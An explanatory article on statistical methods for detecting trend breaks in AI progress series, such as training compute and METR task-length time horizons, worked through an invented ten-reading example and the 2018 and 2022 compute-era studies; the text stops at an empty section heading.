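# Detecting breaks in AI progress trends: compute eras, task-length doubling times and the choice of which data to fit

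## Growth rates, doubling times and what it means for a trend to break

A trend break in AI progress is a date when a measured quantity stops following one growth trend and starts following another. Researchers have reported such breaks in the computing power used to train models (around 2010 and 2018, among other dates), in the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete (2024), and in combined scores of general ability. Breaks matter mainly to forecasters, who tend to fit a line to past data and extend it. If the trend changed two years ago, fitting the whole history gives a different forecast from fitting only the last two years.

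### What the series measure

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects these figures, had estimates for 333 notable models from 2010 to May 2024. The largest estimate was about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for Google's Gemini Ultra.

A time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs for it, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure for METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, ranging from one second to 30 hours. Skilled people did most of the tasks against the clock, and researchers estimated the length of the rest. Each model then attempted each task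 about eight times. Success falls as tasks get longer, and a logistic curve describes the fall:

$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *t* is the human time for the task, and the fit estimates *h* and the steepness *β* separately for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which was four to six times shorter. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take humans two hours, not to how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they finish.

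Composite indices put many tests on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks, and Epoch AI estimates their relative difficulty from the models that have taken more than one of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which resembles the way examiners estimate the ability of pupils and the difficulty of questions together. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and Epoch AI intends a gain of 10 points to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

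### Logarithmic charts and doubling times

Kwa and colleagues put the time horizon of GPT-2, a language model of 2019, at 2 seconds and that of o3, from 2025, at 110 minutes. The ratio is 3,300. On an ordinary chart tall enough for o3, the first several models would lie flat along the bottom edge and a reader could learn nothing about how fast they had improved. A logarithmic axis gives every tenfold rise the same height, so a quantity that multiplies by the same factor each year traces a straight line:

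$$y(t) = y_0\, g^{t} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \log_{10} y(t) = \log_{10} y_0 + t\,\log_{10} g$$

The slope, log₁₀ *g*, is the number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) gained per year, and *g* is the yearly growth factor. The doubling time is the time the quantity takes to double at that rate, which in months is

$$T = \frac{12}{\log_2 g}, \qquad\text{and conversely}\qquad g = 2^{12/T}$$

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, which equals 0.7 orders of magnitude a year or one doubling every 5.2 months.

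Some studies report compute growth as a doubling time and others as a yearly factor. Kwa and colleagues cite a 2018 OpenAI post by Amodei and Hernandez, who found training compute doubling every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. That is 12 / 3.4 = 3.53 doublings a year, or growth of about 11.5x (2 to the power 3.53). Epoch AI's figure for frontier models from 2010 to May 2024 was 5.3x a year, which is 2.41 doublings a year (the base-2 logarithm of 5.3), or one every 5 months. For the years after 2018 Epoch AI preferred 4.2x, which is 2.07 doublings a year, or one every 5.8 months. The slowdown from 5.3x to 4.2x is a fall of about 21% in the yearly factor but 14% in doublings per year, which set the slope on a log-scale chart.

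Trends in composite indices can be fitted without taking logarithms, because the indices' scale is meant to be linear. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. When the index launched, Epoch AI said that a gain of 5 points roughly matched one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still held, 14 points a year would correspond to a doubling about every 4.3 months.

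### Kinks, jumps, smooth acceleration and measurement breaks

An era is the period between two consecutive breaks, to which an analyst fits one trend. An invented series shows the different forms a break can take. In it, the best model's time horizon starts at 1 minute and doubles every year, reaching 16 minutes after four years.

Suppose the task-length horizon has doubled every year and reaches 16 minutes in year four. If it then doubles every six months, it reaches 64 minutes in year five and 256 in year six. This is a kink, because the slope changes but the line stays joined. Suppose instead that a new training method quadruples the horizon at once in year four, from 16 to 64 minutes, and yearly doubling then resumes. The horizon reaches 128 minutes in year five and 256 in year six. This is a jump, because the level shifts (in other jumps the slope changes too). In year six, an analyst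 with no readings for years four and five could not tell the two histories apart. By year seven, the horizon is 1,024 minutes after the kink and 512 after the jump.

Forecasts are far more sensitive to a trend's slope than to its level. Kwa and colleagues gave the example of o1, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 39 minutes. At a doubling time of 218 days, a horizon of one working month (167 hours) was eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away. If o1's true horizon were half as long, that date would slip by 0.6 years, but if the doubling time were twice as long, it would slip by 4.8 years. Slopes also seem to be less affected by measurement error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a re-analysis on the forum LessWrong, varied the treatment of the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% each time, while a systematic error as large as the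 spread between people shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, a bias the re-analysis did not test.

Analysts are debating a case of this kind in Anthropic's models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer thezvi accepts that the public models alone can be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but says this reading fails once the company's unreleased internal models are included. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

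Smooth acceleration has no break date. If the first doubling in the invented series takes 12 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the durations of infinitely many doublings add up to 120 months, so the curve goes to infinity within ten years. This is called hyperbolic growth. Two straight segments fitted to its early part would meet at a kink that corresponds to no event. *Think Fast* (2026), a study of the time horizons of models that answer without writing out their reasoning, found that an exponential accounted for 87% of the variance in its data, a hyperbola for 82% and a straight line on an ordinary scale for 46%. The gap between the first two is small, and part of the case against the hyperbola was practical, since the date at which it reaches infinity varied widely when the researchers resampled the data.

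Growth can also slow. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted S-shaped curves to METR's horizons and projected a plateau in the near future. Its curves had a smaller error than METR's exponential, but they also had more parameters, which the paper acknowledges makes the comparison less than rigorous. METR objects to such fits because the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data produce very different estimated ceilings.

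A measurement break is an apparent change of trend that comes from a change in the tasks, data or scoring. For example, if the evaluators in year four of the invented series started timing the tasks with people who took twice as long, the next model would score 32 minutes instead of 16. The chart would show a jump without any extra gain in ability.

METR's own series has been through something similar, more than once. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and moved to new testing software. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 had fallen by 35% and 57%, and those for the newer GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had risen by 55% and 11%, so the line tilted upwards. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different spread of difficulty. It re-measured only 14 of its 33 models, and for the three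 oldest it carried over the values from the old suite. A line through the whole history therefore passes over a splice in 2023, close to where analysts look for a speed-up. (The doubling time over the full period stayed at 196 days, with a slightly less straight fit.)

In March, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting error in which a penalty term had flattened the logistic curves. This tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, which made progress look faster than it was. The correction cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on those of earlier models. In November, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds much longer tasks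 and more open-ended ones, so the measure has changed again.

### Why these series are hard to test

The formal tests for a break, which the next section explains, all work better with many evenly spaced, independent and exact observations, but AI series have few of these.

These trends are fitted to few points. Kwa and colleagues had 12 frontier models for the six years from 2019 to 2025, so they declined to fit anything more complex than an exponential. Three of the 12 date from 2022 or earlier, two from 2023 and seven from 2024 and early 2025. A change of pace in 2021 would barely show in such data, while the cluster of recent models makes it tempting to see one in the last two years. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of research judgment, allowed a break at any release that left at least three models on each side. A line has two parameters, so a line fitted to three models leaves only one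 spare observation to check it against.

Each data point is also uncertain. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The blog post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the intervals for GPT-4 (March 2023) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) overlap substantially, although users could see that the later model was far more capable. The trend is visible over several years but lost in the noise over the shorter windows in which a recent break would have to appear. The longest tasks are a particular worry because people had completed only 5 of the 31 in the January suite under timed conditions. METR acknowledges that a systematic error in the estimated lengths of the others could distort the apparent acceleration of 2025.

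Coverage depends on METR's staff time as well as on the developers. The tracker carries a warning against treating it as a complete record of the most capable models, and it lists Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a value.

Most analysts then deliberately discard much of the data and keep only frontier models, meaning those that set a record or ranked near the top when they were released. This excludes weak and specialised systems, but analysts must choose where to set the cutoff. Epoch AI counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute at its release. Its earlier definition counted models well above the average for a two-year window. On the same data, the earlier definition gives growth of 3.7x a year from 2010 to May 2024, while the current one gives 5.3x. The choice of definition changes the estimated growth rate by more than the reported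 2018 slowdown does. When measurements are noisy, a rule that admits only record-setters also favours models that were measured too high. One such measurement can exclude every later release until a model beats it, which produces a flat stretch followed by a sudden rise.

Compute figures have a different kind of error, since they are Epoch AI's estimates and many models have no estimate. Random errors mostly just widen the scatter. An error shared by all the estimates from one period is worse, because it will bend the fitted line where that period begins.

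Finally, successive models are not independent data points. METR's early set includes four versions of GPT-4 and two of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and all the models face the same tasks, so an unusually easy suite raises every horizon. Kwa and colleagues reasonably conclude that they can trust the slope more than any single horizon. But this correlation makes it harder to test for a break. Four related models may all be above the old trend line because of the same chance factor, and a test that treats them as independent will overstate the evidence for a break.

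### False breaks and missed breaks

An analyst reports a false break when the underlying trend did not change. An analyst misses a break by failing to detect a real change or choosing to ignore it. Stricter standards of evidence make false breaks rarer and missed breaks more common, and with a dozen data points no standard makes both rare.

A forecast depends on whether the forecaster decides that the trend has broken. Suppose a quantity has doubled every six months for years, but its last few data points suggest a doubling time of four months. Over the next three years, the old trend implies growth of 64x and the new one 512x. The forecast will therefore be eight times too high if the forecaster accepts a false break, or eight times too low if they miss a real one. This factor doubles with each further year.

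## How the tests for a break work

To test for a break, an analyst fits one straight line to the logarithm of the series, then fits separate lines before and after some date and measures how much better the separate lines fit. Two lines never fit worse than one, because they have more adjustable parameters, so the analyst has to judge how large an improvement would be surprising if the trend had never changed. This is fairly easy if the analyst chose the date beforehand, and much harder if the analyst used the same data to choose it.

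### A date fixed in advance

An invented series of ten half-yearly readings, measured in doublings above a starting level, runs 0.2, 0.9, 2.0, 3.1, 3.8, 5.2, 6.4, 8.0, 9.6 and 10.8. A reading of 3.1 means the quantity is about 8.6 times its starting level (2 to the power 3.1). Suppose an analyst decided before seeing any readings to test for a break after the fifth.

Chow (1960), in *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions*, set out the standard method. The analyst squares the vertical distance between each reading and its line and adds the squares up. Call the total S₁ for the single line and S₂ for the two lines together. Then

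$$F = \frac{(S_1 - S_2)/k}{S_2/(n-2k)}$$

where *k* is the number of parameters in a line (two, its level and its slope) and *n* is the number of readings. The top of the fraction is the improvement in fit per extra parameter. The bottom is the remaining scatter per spare reading, since two lines use up four of the ten readings and leave six.

A single line fitted to the invented series has a slope of 1.20 doublings per half-year and S₁ = 1.38. Two lines have slopes of 0.94 and 1.44 and S₂ = 0.128, so F = 0.626 / 0.0213 = 29.3. The doubling time is 5.0 months for the single line, and 6.4 and 4.2 months for the two lines.

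If there is no break, and the errors are independent, normally distributed and equally large throughout, F exceeds 5.14, the 5% critical value, only 5% of the time. Under the same assumptions, with two parameters, the probability of a value of at least F is (1 + 2F/*d*) to the power −*d*/2, where *d* is the number of spare readings. For an F of 29.3 and six spare readings, this is about 0.08%, which is strong evidence of a break.

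The assumption of equally large errors often fails in AI series, where the newest models have the least certain scores. In the lectures *Structural Breaks*, Hansen (2012) recommends the closely related Wald test because it can allow for a different error variance on each side of the break.

### Choosing the date after seeing the data

Analysts of AI trends rarely choose a break date in advance. They test where a chart seems to steepen. The table gives the results for the invented series at every date that leaves at least three readings on each side.

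| Split after reading | Doubling time before (months) | Doubling time after (months) | Total squared error | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 0.423 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 6.1 | 4.2 | 0.119 | 31.8 |
| 5 | 6.4 | 4.2 | 0.128 | 29.3 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 0.181 | 19.9 |
| 7 | 5.8 | 4.3 | 0.240 | 14.3 |

All five values of F are above 5.14, but that doesn't imply five breaks, because a split near the right date captures most of the same change. F is highest for the split after the fourth reading, not the fifth.

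Even if the trend had never changed, random errors would make some dates look more like a bend than others, and an analyst who searched the chart would pick the date that looked most like one. The F at that date is the largest of five, but the threshold of 5.14 is for an F at a date chosen without looking at the data. If the five F values were independent, at least one would exceed the threshold 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). The tests overlap heavily, so the true rate is lower, but it is still well above 5%.

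Hansen (1992) explains why dating a break to a famous event does not solve the problem of choosing the date from the data. Economists believe the 1974 oil shock slowed output because a slowdown followed it, so they cannot use the same output data to test whether 1974 was a break. Similarly, an analyst who dates a break to the release of a celebrated AI model has usually picked that model after seeing the progress that followed.

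Quandt proposed in 1960 that analysts calculate the statistic at every possible break date and report the largest value. According to Hansen, few did so, because nobody had worked out how large that value tends to be when there is no break. Andrews published the critical values in 1993. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, corrected an error in them and recalculated the rest with 100,000 simulations each. For two parameters and a search over the middle 70% of a long series, the 5% critical value is 11.72, or 5.86 per parameter, the scale on which F is measured. On that scale, the critical value for a date fixed in advance is 3.00 in a long series.

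The 5% threshold rises with the width of the search, from 5.39 per parameter for the middle half of the series to 6.40 for the middle 90%. In a search over the middle 70%, the statistic exceeds 5.00 a tenth of the time when there is no break, so an analyst who applies the usual threshold of 3.00 to that search will report a false break well over a tenth of the time.

These values are for long series, and in short ones the largest-F test finds breaks far too often. Hansen's lectures give an example from quarterly US GDP between 1960 and 2011. With seven parameters, the largest statistic was 27, just above the 1% critical value of 26.72. Hansen then simulated series without a break, using the regressors and error sizes of the actual data, and 10.6% of them had a statistic that large, so the apparent break was no longer significant. The GDP series had about 200 quarters, and AI series are often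 a tenth as long.

With ten readings, a cruder correction is safer. An analyst who tries five dates and wants at most a 5% chance of a false break overall can require each date to pass at the 1% level, which raises the threshold from 5.14 to 10.9. The invented series still passes, with an F of 31.8. If there were no break, the chance of an F at least that high would be 0.06% at any one date, and at most about 0.3% across all five.

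The break in the example is still significant after allowing for the search over dates because the readings lie very close to their lines, typically within 0.15 of a doubling. If each reading were three times as far from its line, the slopes would be the same, but F at the fifth reading would fall to 3.3, below even the threshold for a date fixed in advance. The scatter would then be about 0.44 of a doubling, which is still modest for AI measurements. METR's 95% interval for the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, spans about 3.5 doublings.

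### Trends and correlated errors

Andrews's thresholds also apply only when the explanatory variables have no trend. In a chart of AI progress, the explanatory variable is the calendar date, which always rises. The 5.86 figure therefore shows roughly how much searching for a break date raises the threshold, but it is not a valid threshold for these series.

Correlated errors, where one reading above the trend tends to follow another, cause a larger problem. In the invented series, the first two readings lie above the single line, the next five below it and the last three above it. The correlation between each error and the next is about 0.5. A break produces this pattern, but an unbroken trend with correlated errors can too, and the F test counts the whole pattern as evidence for a break.

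In a long series, a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring errors makes the variance of a fitted slope three times what the standard formula gives (1.5 divided by 0.5). A correlation of 0.8 makes it nine times what the formula gives (1.8 divided by 0.2). An F statistic that ignores the correlation is too high by about the same factor, so an analyst who uses the ordinary threshold will report many false breaks.

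In the extreme case, which statisticians call a unit root, errors never fade, so a lucky leap raises all later readings. An analyst who believes this should compare the steps between readings instead of the readings themselves. In the invented series, the steps average 0.9 doublings up to the fifth reading and 1.4 afterwards. A standard comparison of the two averages gives a probability of about 1% for a date fixed in advance, and up to about 5% after allowing for a search over five dates. With independent errors, the figures were 0.08% and 0.3%. The evidence for a break is therefore strong if errors are independent and borderline if they never fade, and ten readings are too few to check which assumption is right.

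Kejriwal and Perron explain in *A sequential procedure to determine the number of breaks in trend* that a test for a break depends on whether the errors fade, while a test of whether the errors fade can go wrong if it ignores a break. The analyst therefore cannot settle whether the errors fade first and then test for a break.

Perron and Yabu (2005), in *Testing for Shifts in Trend with an Integrated or Stationary Noise Component*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2009, devised a test that works in both cases. They model each error as a fraction α of the previous error plus a new random part:

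$$u_t = \alpha\, u_{t-1} + e_t$$

If α is below 1 the errors fade, and if α equals 1 they accumulate. For each candidate date, the analyst fits a broken trend and estimates α from the residuals. Such estimates tend to be too low when α is near 1, so the analyst corrects them upwards. If the corrected estimate is within a certain margin of 1, usually one over the square root of the number of readings, the analyst sets it to exactly 1. With ten readings, the analyst would therefore set any corrected estimate above about 0.68 to 1.

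The analyst then subtracts α times the previous reading from each reading, does the same to the trend terms, and refits. This removes most of the correlation. A Wald test on the refitted line measures the change of slope, or of slope and level together. Finally, the analyst combines the results for all the candidate dates into one statistic, an average that gives most weight to the dates with the strongest evidence:

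$$\log\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{\text{dates}} e^{W/2}\Big)$$

Here *W* is the Wald statistic at one date and *T* is the number of readings. The critical values of this average hardly depend on whether the errors fade or accumulate. In Kejriwal and Perron's version, which tests for a second kink, the 5% value is 2.19 if errors fade and 2.22 if they accumulate, when the search leaves out 15% of the readings at each end. An analyst can use the larger value in either case.

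Perron and Yabu report that in many cases their test finds breaks nearly as well as one that uses the true α. But AI series fit the test's assumptions badly. It assumes that a constant proportion of each error carries over to the next reading, which requires evenly spaced readings, and AI companies release models at irregular intervals, sometimes several in a month. A dozen readings also give a poor estimate of α.

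### Several breaks at unknown dates

A long series may break more than once. Bai and Perron addressed this in 1998 by choosing the set of break dates that minimises the total squared error. Trying every combination of dates quickly becomes impractical as the number of breaks grows. In *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models*, Bai and Perron (2003) described a shortcut using dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by reusing the stored answers to smaller ones.

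The shortcut works because a series has far fewer segments than combinations of segments. Ten readings contain only 55 possible segments, counting single readings. The analyst fits a line to each one that is long enough and records its squared error. Write S(*i*+1, *j*) for the error of the line through readings *i*+1 to *j*, and C with subscript *m* for the smallest total error when the analyst divides the first *j* readings into *m* segments. Then

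$$C_m(j) = \min_i \big[\, C_{m-1}(i) + S(i+1,\, j)\,\big]$$

To fit two breaks to the invented series, with at least three readings in each segment, the analyst finds the best way to split the readings before the last segment in two. The last segment can start only at the seventh or eighth reading. If it starts at the seventh, the lowest total error is 0.108 for the first six readings plus 0.048 for the last four, or 0.156. If it starts at the eighth, the lowest total is 0.055 for the first seven plus 0.027 for the last three, or 0.081 when the errors are added before rounding. The best pair of breaks therefore comes after the fourth and seventh readings. Adding a third or fourth break in a longer series takes very little extra computation, because the segment errors are already stored.

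Allowing more breaks reduces the error, so the analyst has to decide when to stop adding them. In Bai and Perron's sequential test, the analyst starts with the best fit for a given number of breaks and looks for one more inside each segment. The strongest result must pass a threshold that rises with the number of segments, and the analyst stops when no new break passes it. In the invented series, a second break reduces the error from 0.119 to 0.081, which gives an F of 0.9. The doubling times on either side of that break are 4.6 and 4.3 months, so the second break adds almost nothing.

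In their survey *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, Casini and Perron (2018) warn against applying the sequential test mechanically because it sometimes stops too early. This typically happens when a series speeds up and later returns to its old pace. A search for a single break may then find little evidence of a change, since any one split leaves a mix of both paces on one side. They recommend first testing the hypothesis of no breaks against any number up to a maximum, usually five, and then using the sequential test to decide how many there are.

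For many kinds of data, an analyst can find several breaks by locating the strongest one, splitting the series there, and repeating the search in each part. Yang showed in 2017 that this procedure can fail for breaks in a straight-line trend, such as those sought in AI charts, because the best single break need not be close to any true one.

Bai and Perron also require a minimum segment length. A line through two readings fits them exactly, so a search without a minimum could treat any unusual pair of readings at the end of the chart as a separate segment with no squared error. A longer minimum gives fewer false positives but prevents the test from finding recent breaks. The critical values depend on the minimum, so an analyst should fix it before looking at the data.

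Kejriwal and Perron point out that Bai and Perron's original theory covers neither trends nor errors that accumulate. Minimising the squared error is still a reasonable way to estimate the dates of breaks in a trending series, but the thresholds need to come from elsewhere. Kejriwal and Perron provide them by applying Perron and Yabu's test to each segment in turn.

### Lines that must join

Bai and Perron's method fits each segment on its own, so the fitted lines can jump at a break. Estima, a statistical software company, notes in its documentation that the method cannot handle a kink, where the slope changes but the lines still meet. The dynamic programming shortcut requires calculating each segment's error separately, which is impossible if each line has to start where the previous one ended.

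Segmented regression fits the joined version directly:

$$y_t = a + b\,t + c\,\max(0,\; t - \tau)$$

The slope is *b* before the break date τ and *b* + *c* after it. For any given τ, fitting the model is an ordinary regression, so the analyst tries a fine grid of dates and keeps the one with the smallest squared error. The date can fall between two data points.

Splitting the invented series after the fifth reading and fitting a separate line to each part gives two lines that cross at 5.4, between the fifth and sixth readings. The best joined fit therefore uses the same two lines and has the same squared error, 0.128, with one fewer parameter.

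Splitting the data after the fourth reading gave a slightly smaller error, but the two fitted lines do not meet between the fourth and fifth readings. Halfway between those readings, the second line is almost half a doubling below the first, which would mean that the quantity suddenly lost more than a quarter of its value. That makes no sense for a series of record-setting models. An analyst who requires the lines to join will date the break one reading later, which is better justified.

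### Information criteria

An information criterion gives each fit a single score for closeness to the data and number of parameters. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, is

$$\mathrm{BIC} = n \ln(S/n) + p \ln n$$

where *S* is the squared error and *p* the number of parameters. Lower is better. With ten readings each extra parameter adds 2.3 to the score, so it has to reduce the first term by more than that. For one line, *p* is 2 and the BIC is −15.2. For two lines it is −32.1, counting five parameters: two levels, two slopes and the break date. The date counts because the analyst chose it to fit the data. Leaving it out would improve the score to −34.4 without any change in the fit.

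The joined kink has four parameters, including the date, and its BIC is also −34.4, the lowest of the fits tried here. Three separate lines with two breaks have eight parameters and a BIC of −29.7, so by this score the second break does not improve the fit enough to justify its extra parameters.

The Akaike information criterion, or AIC, replaces ln *n* with 2. For ten readings the two penalties are almost the same. For several hundred, BIC's penalty per parameter is about three times as large, so AIC will more often allow an extra break. In very short series statisticians add a correction to AIC:

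$$\mathrm{AICc} = n\ln(S/n) + 2p + \frac{2p(p+1)}{n-p-1}$$

Here *p* also counts the variance of the errors. The corrected AIC is −9.8 for one line, −3.6 for two separate lines and −18.6 for the joined kink. One line therefore scores better than two separate lines on this measure, even though F is 29.3 and the BIC is 17 points better for two lines. With ten readings, the choice of penalty and the decision to join the lines can reverse the ranking, so an analyst should report several criteria, not just the most favourable.

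Information criteria let an analyst compare a single line, a kink, a jump and a smooth curve on the same scale, but they give no false-alarm rate. The formulas above also assume independent errors, so correlated errors make fits with breaks look better than they should, just as they raise F. Casini and Perron cite simulations in which the sequential test found the right number of breaks more reliably than information criteria did.

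### How precisely an analyst can date a break

Even with strong evidence that a break happened, its date may be uncertain. Analysts usually plot the squared error against every candidate date. A sharp V means the data locate the break well, and a shallow basin means many dates fit about equally well. In the invented series, the fourth and fifth readings give almost the same squared error.

In 1997 Bai derived a confidence interval for the date of a break. Its width is proportional to the variance of the errors and inversely proportional to the square of the change, so halving the change makes the interval four times as wide. Casini and Perron note that when breaks are small, these intervals contain the true date less often than they should. In 2007 Elliott and Müller proposed an alternative that is more reliable but often much wider.

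Hansen's lectures show how much the confidence interval for a break date can depend on the method. For the growth equation for US GDP, the estimated break date was the end of 1980. Bai's 90% interval ran from the second quarter of 1979 to the second quarter of 1982, while Elliott and Müller's ran from 1981 to 2011, almost to the end of the data. For the variance of GDP growth, which fell sharply in the 1980s, Bai's interval was three quarters long and Elliott and Müller's was 13 years long.

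Results can also depend on the software. In *Validating multiple structural change models*, Zeileis and Kleiber repeated Bai and Perron's published examples in another program. They confirmed most of the results but could not reproduce some of the intervals for break dates, apparently because of numerical problems in the original software.

Many analysts of AI trends use the bootstrap instead, which replaces theory with repeated simulation. The analyst fits the broken trend and keeps the fitted lines and the errors, then draws errors at random with replacement, adds them to the fitted lines to make a new series, and finds the best break date in that series. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the dates forms the confidence interval for the break date. If the errors are correlated, the analyst must draw them in consecutive blocks to preserve the correlation, but a series of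 ten or twelve readings has too few blocks for this to work well.

A bootstrap interval is not evidence that the break exists, because every simulated series contains the break that the analyst put there, and the search would return some best date even for a straight line. To test whether a break exists, the analyst should simulate from the single line instead, record the largest F each time, and count how often that F reaches the value in the actual data.

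The exact date of a break often matters less for forecasts than the pace after it. In the table above, the doubling time after the break stays between 4.1 and 4.5 months whichever date the analyst picks.

### Breaks in the last few readings

The most useful break for a forecaster is a recent one, and this is also the hardest kind to detect. The slope of a line through *m* evenly spaced readings has a standard error of

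$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{12}{m(m^2-1)}}$$

where σ is the typical size of the errors. Suppose that σ is half a doubling and the slope has just risen from 0.94 to 1.44 doublings per half-year. After three readings the standard error of the new slope is 0.35, so the 95% range for the doubling time runs from about 2.8 to 8.2 months, which includes the old pace of 6.4. After five readings the standard error is 0.16 and the range is about 3.4 to 5.3 months. Detecting even this fairly large change would take about two years of readings.

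The largest-F test makes the problem worse, because it usually leaves out the first and last 15% of the series as possible break points. Chow also had a test for a few new readings, which checks whether they fall where the old line predicts. *Dummy variables and predictive tests* (Dufour, 1980) showed a convenient way to do this test, by giving each new reading its own adjustable parameter. Testing the last two readings of the invented series against the first eight gives an F of 4.4, below the threshold of 5.14, even though both readings are about one doubling above the line through the first eight.

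Chow's version requires independent, normally distributed errors even when the series is long, because averaging two or three readings does not smooth out unusual errors. *End-of-Sample Instability Tests* (Andrews, 2003) avoids the normality assumption by comparing how far the last *m* readings depart from the trend with how far each earlier block of *m* readings does. If fewer than 5% of the earlier blocks depart at least as far, the end of the series is unusual.

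This works well with hundreds of observations but not with ten. If the last three of ten readings are being tested for a break, the first seven contain only five overlapping blocks of three to compare them with. Even if nothing had changed, the last block would be the most extreme of the six about one time in six. The method also requires a process that is stable apart from the possible break, and its result can depend on how it treats correlated errors. Hansen tested the last three years of US data for a change in how well the equation forecast GDP three quarters ahead. One version of the test gave a probability of 0.02, and a version that used the correlation of the errors gave 0.29.

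### Scoring on later data

The analyst can also wait and see which fit better predicts new readings. This avoids most of the problems with thresholds, as long as the analyst makes the forecasts before those readings arrive.

If the invented series had only eight readings, the best split would be after the fourth, with an F of 12.7. For a date fixed in advance, the probability of an F at least this large without a real break is 1.8%. Three dates leave at least three readings on each side, and searching all of them raises that probability to at most 5.5%, so a strict analyst using a 5% threshold would not report a break.

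One line through all eight readings forecasts 8.65 and 9.75 for the next two, while a line through the last four forecasts 9.30 and 10.68. The actual readings were 9.6 and 10.8, so the single line was too low by 0.95 and 1.05 doublings, and the line through the last four by 0.30 and 0.12. A 5% threshold limits false breaks, but here it would have caused the strict analyst to miss the break and forecast about half the quantity's actual size at the tenth reading.

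One comparison of this kind proves little, since a single unusual model can decide the result. Analysts therefore repeat it from many dates, fitting only the data available at each one, and average the forecast errors. These errors are correlated, because forecasts from neighbouring dates use almost the same data and are affected by the same unexpected results. A series of a dozen models may contain only one or two independent tests of a recent break, and the analyst can get more only by waiting for new models or looking at other series.

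## Training compute divided into eras: the studies of 2018 and 2022

Training compute is the longest series in AI research, with estimates going back to the 1950s, so it should be among the easiest to test for breaks. The eras that forecasters usually cite come from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, and *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues. In both studies, the researchers placed the era boundaries by looking at charts and the history of the field, without relying on the tests described above.

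### A 3.4-month doubling time from 15 systems

Amodei and Hernandez plotted 15 systems, from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to AlphaZero, a late 2017 program that learned board games by playing against itself. They chose well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail to estimate it. Where they could, they counted the operations in one training step and multiplied by the number of steps. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by the training time and by about a third of each chip's top speed. For AlexNet the two methods gave 4.7 × 10¹⁷ and 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. They aimed for estimates within a factor of two or three of the true value.

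Along the line of best fit, training compute doubled every 3.4 months. The compute used in the largest training run grew more than 300,000-fold over the period, or about 18 doublings, which would take 62 months at that rate. That is close to the 61 months between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, the Go program with the largest training run in the set. If compute had doubled every two years, as Moore's law would suggest, it would have grown only about sevenfold.

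The post also describes four eras "roughly" visible in the graph. Before 2012, few researchers trained on graphics processing units (GPUs). From 2012 to 2014 most results used one to eight GPUs, and from 2014 to 2016 the large ones used 10 to 100. In 2016 and 2017, specialised chips and better ways of dividing the work allowed much larger runs. The eras are based on hardware and technique, and Amodei and Hernandez fitted a single line to all 15 systems, so they did not claim that the pace of growth changed between 2012 and 2018.

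They expected cost to limit the trend eventually, and warned that past trends cannot show how long a trend will last. But they thought it would be a mistake to be confident that this one would stop in the short term. Less than two months later, Carey (2018) examined how long such growth could continue in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a post on the AI Impacts site. According to another post there, he expected the growth to reach physical and financial limits within the decade.

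### A slow era before 2012

In November 2019 Girish Sastry and three colleagues at OpenAI extended the chart back to 1959. By Sevilla and colleagues' count, they added ten papers, beginning with the perceptron, an early neural network. The compute used in these older results doubled about every two years. The researchers saw little sign of the field's booms and busts in the data, and divided the history into an era before 2012, when compute growth roughly followed Moore's law, and a "modern era" afterward.

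The 2012 date is when the 2018 dataset began, and nobody estimated it from the combined data. The boundary between the eras is therefore also where two sets of estimates join. The estimates for years before 2012 are rougher, because the researchers aimed only for the right order of magnitude.

Errors of that size could create a false jump in 2012, but they can't explain the change of slope. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, whereas the 53 years from 1959 to 2012 contain about 26 doublings at the slow pace and would contain 187 at the fast one. The growth rate did change, but the date is uncertain by several years because the data include only 15 recent systems and ten old ones.

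### The stall after 2017

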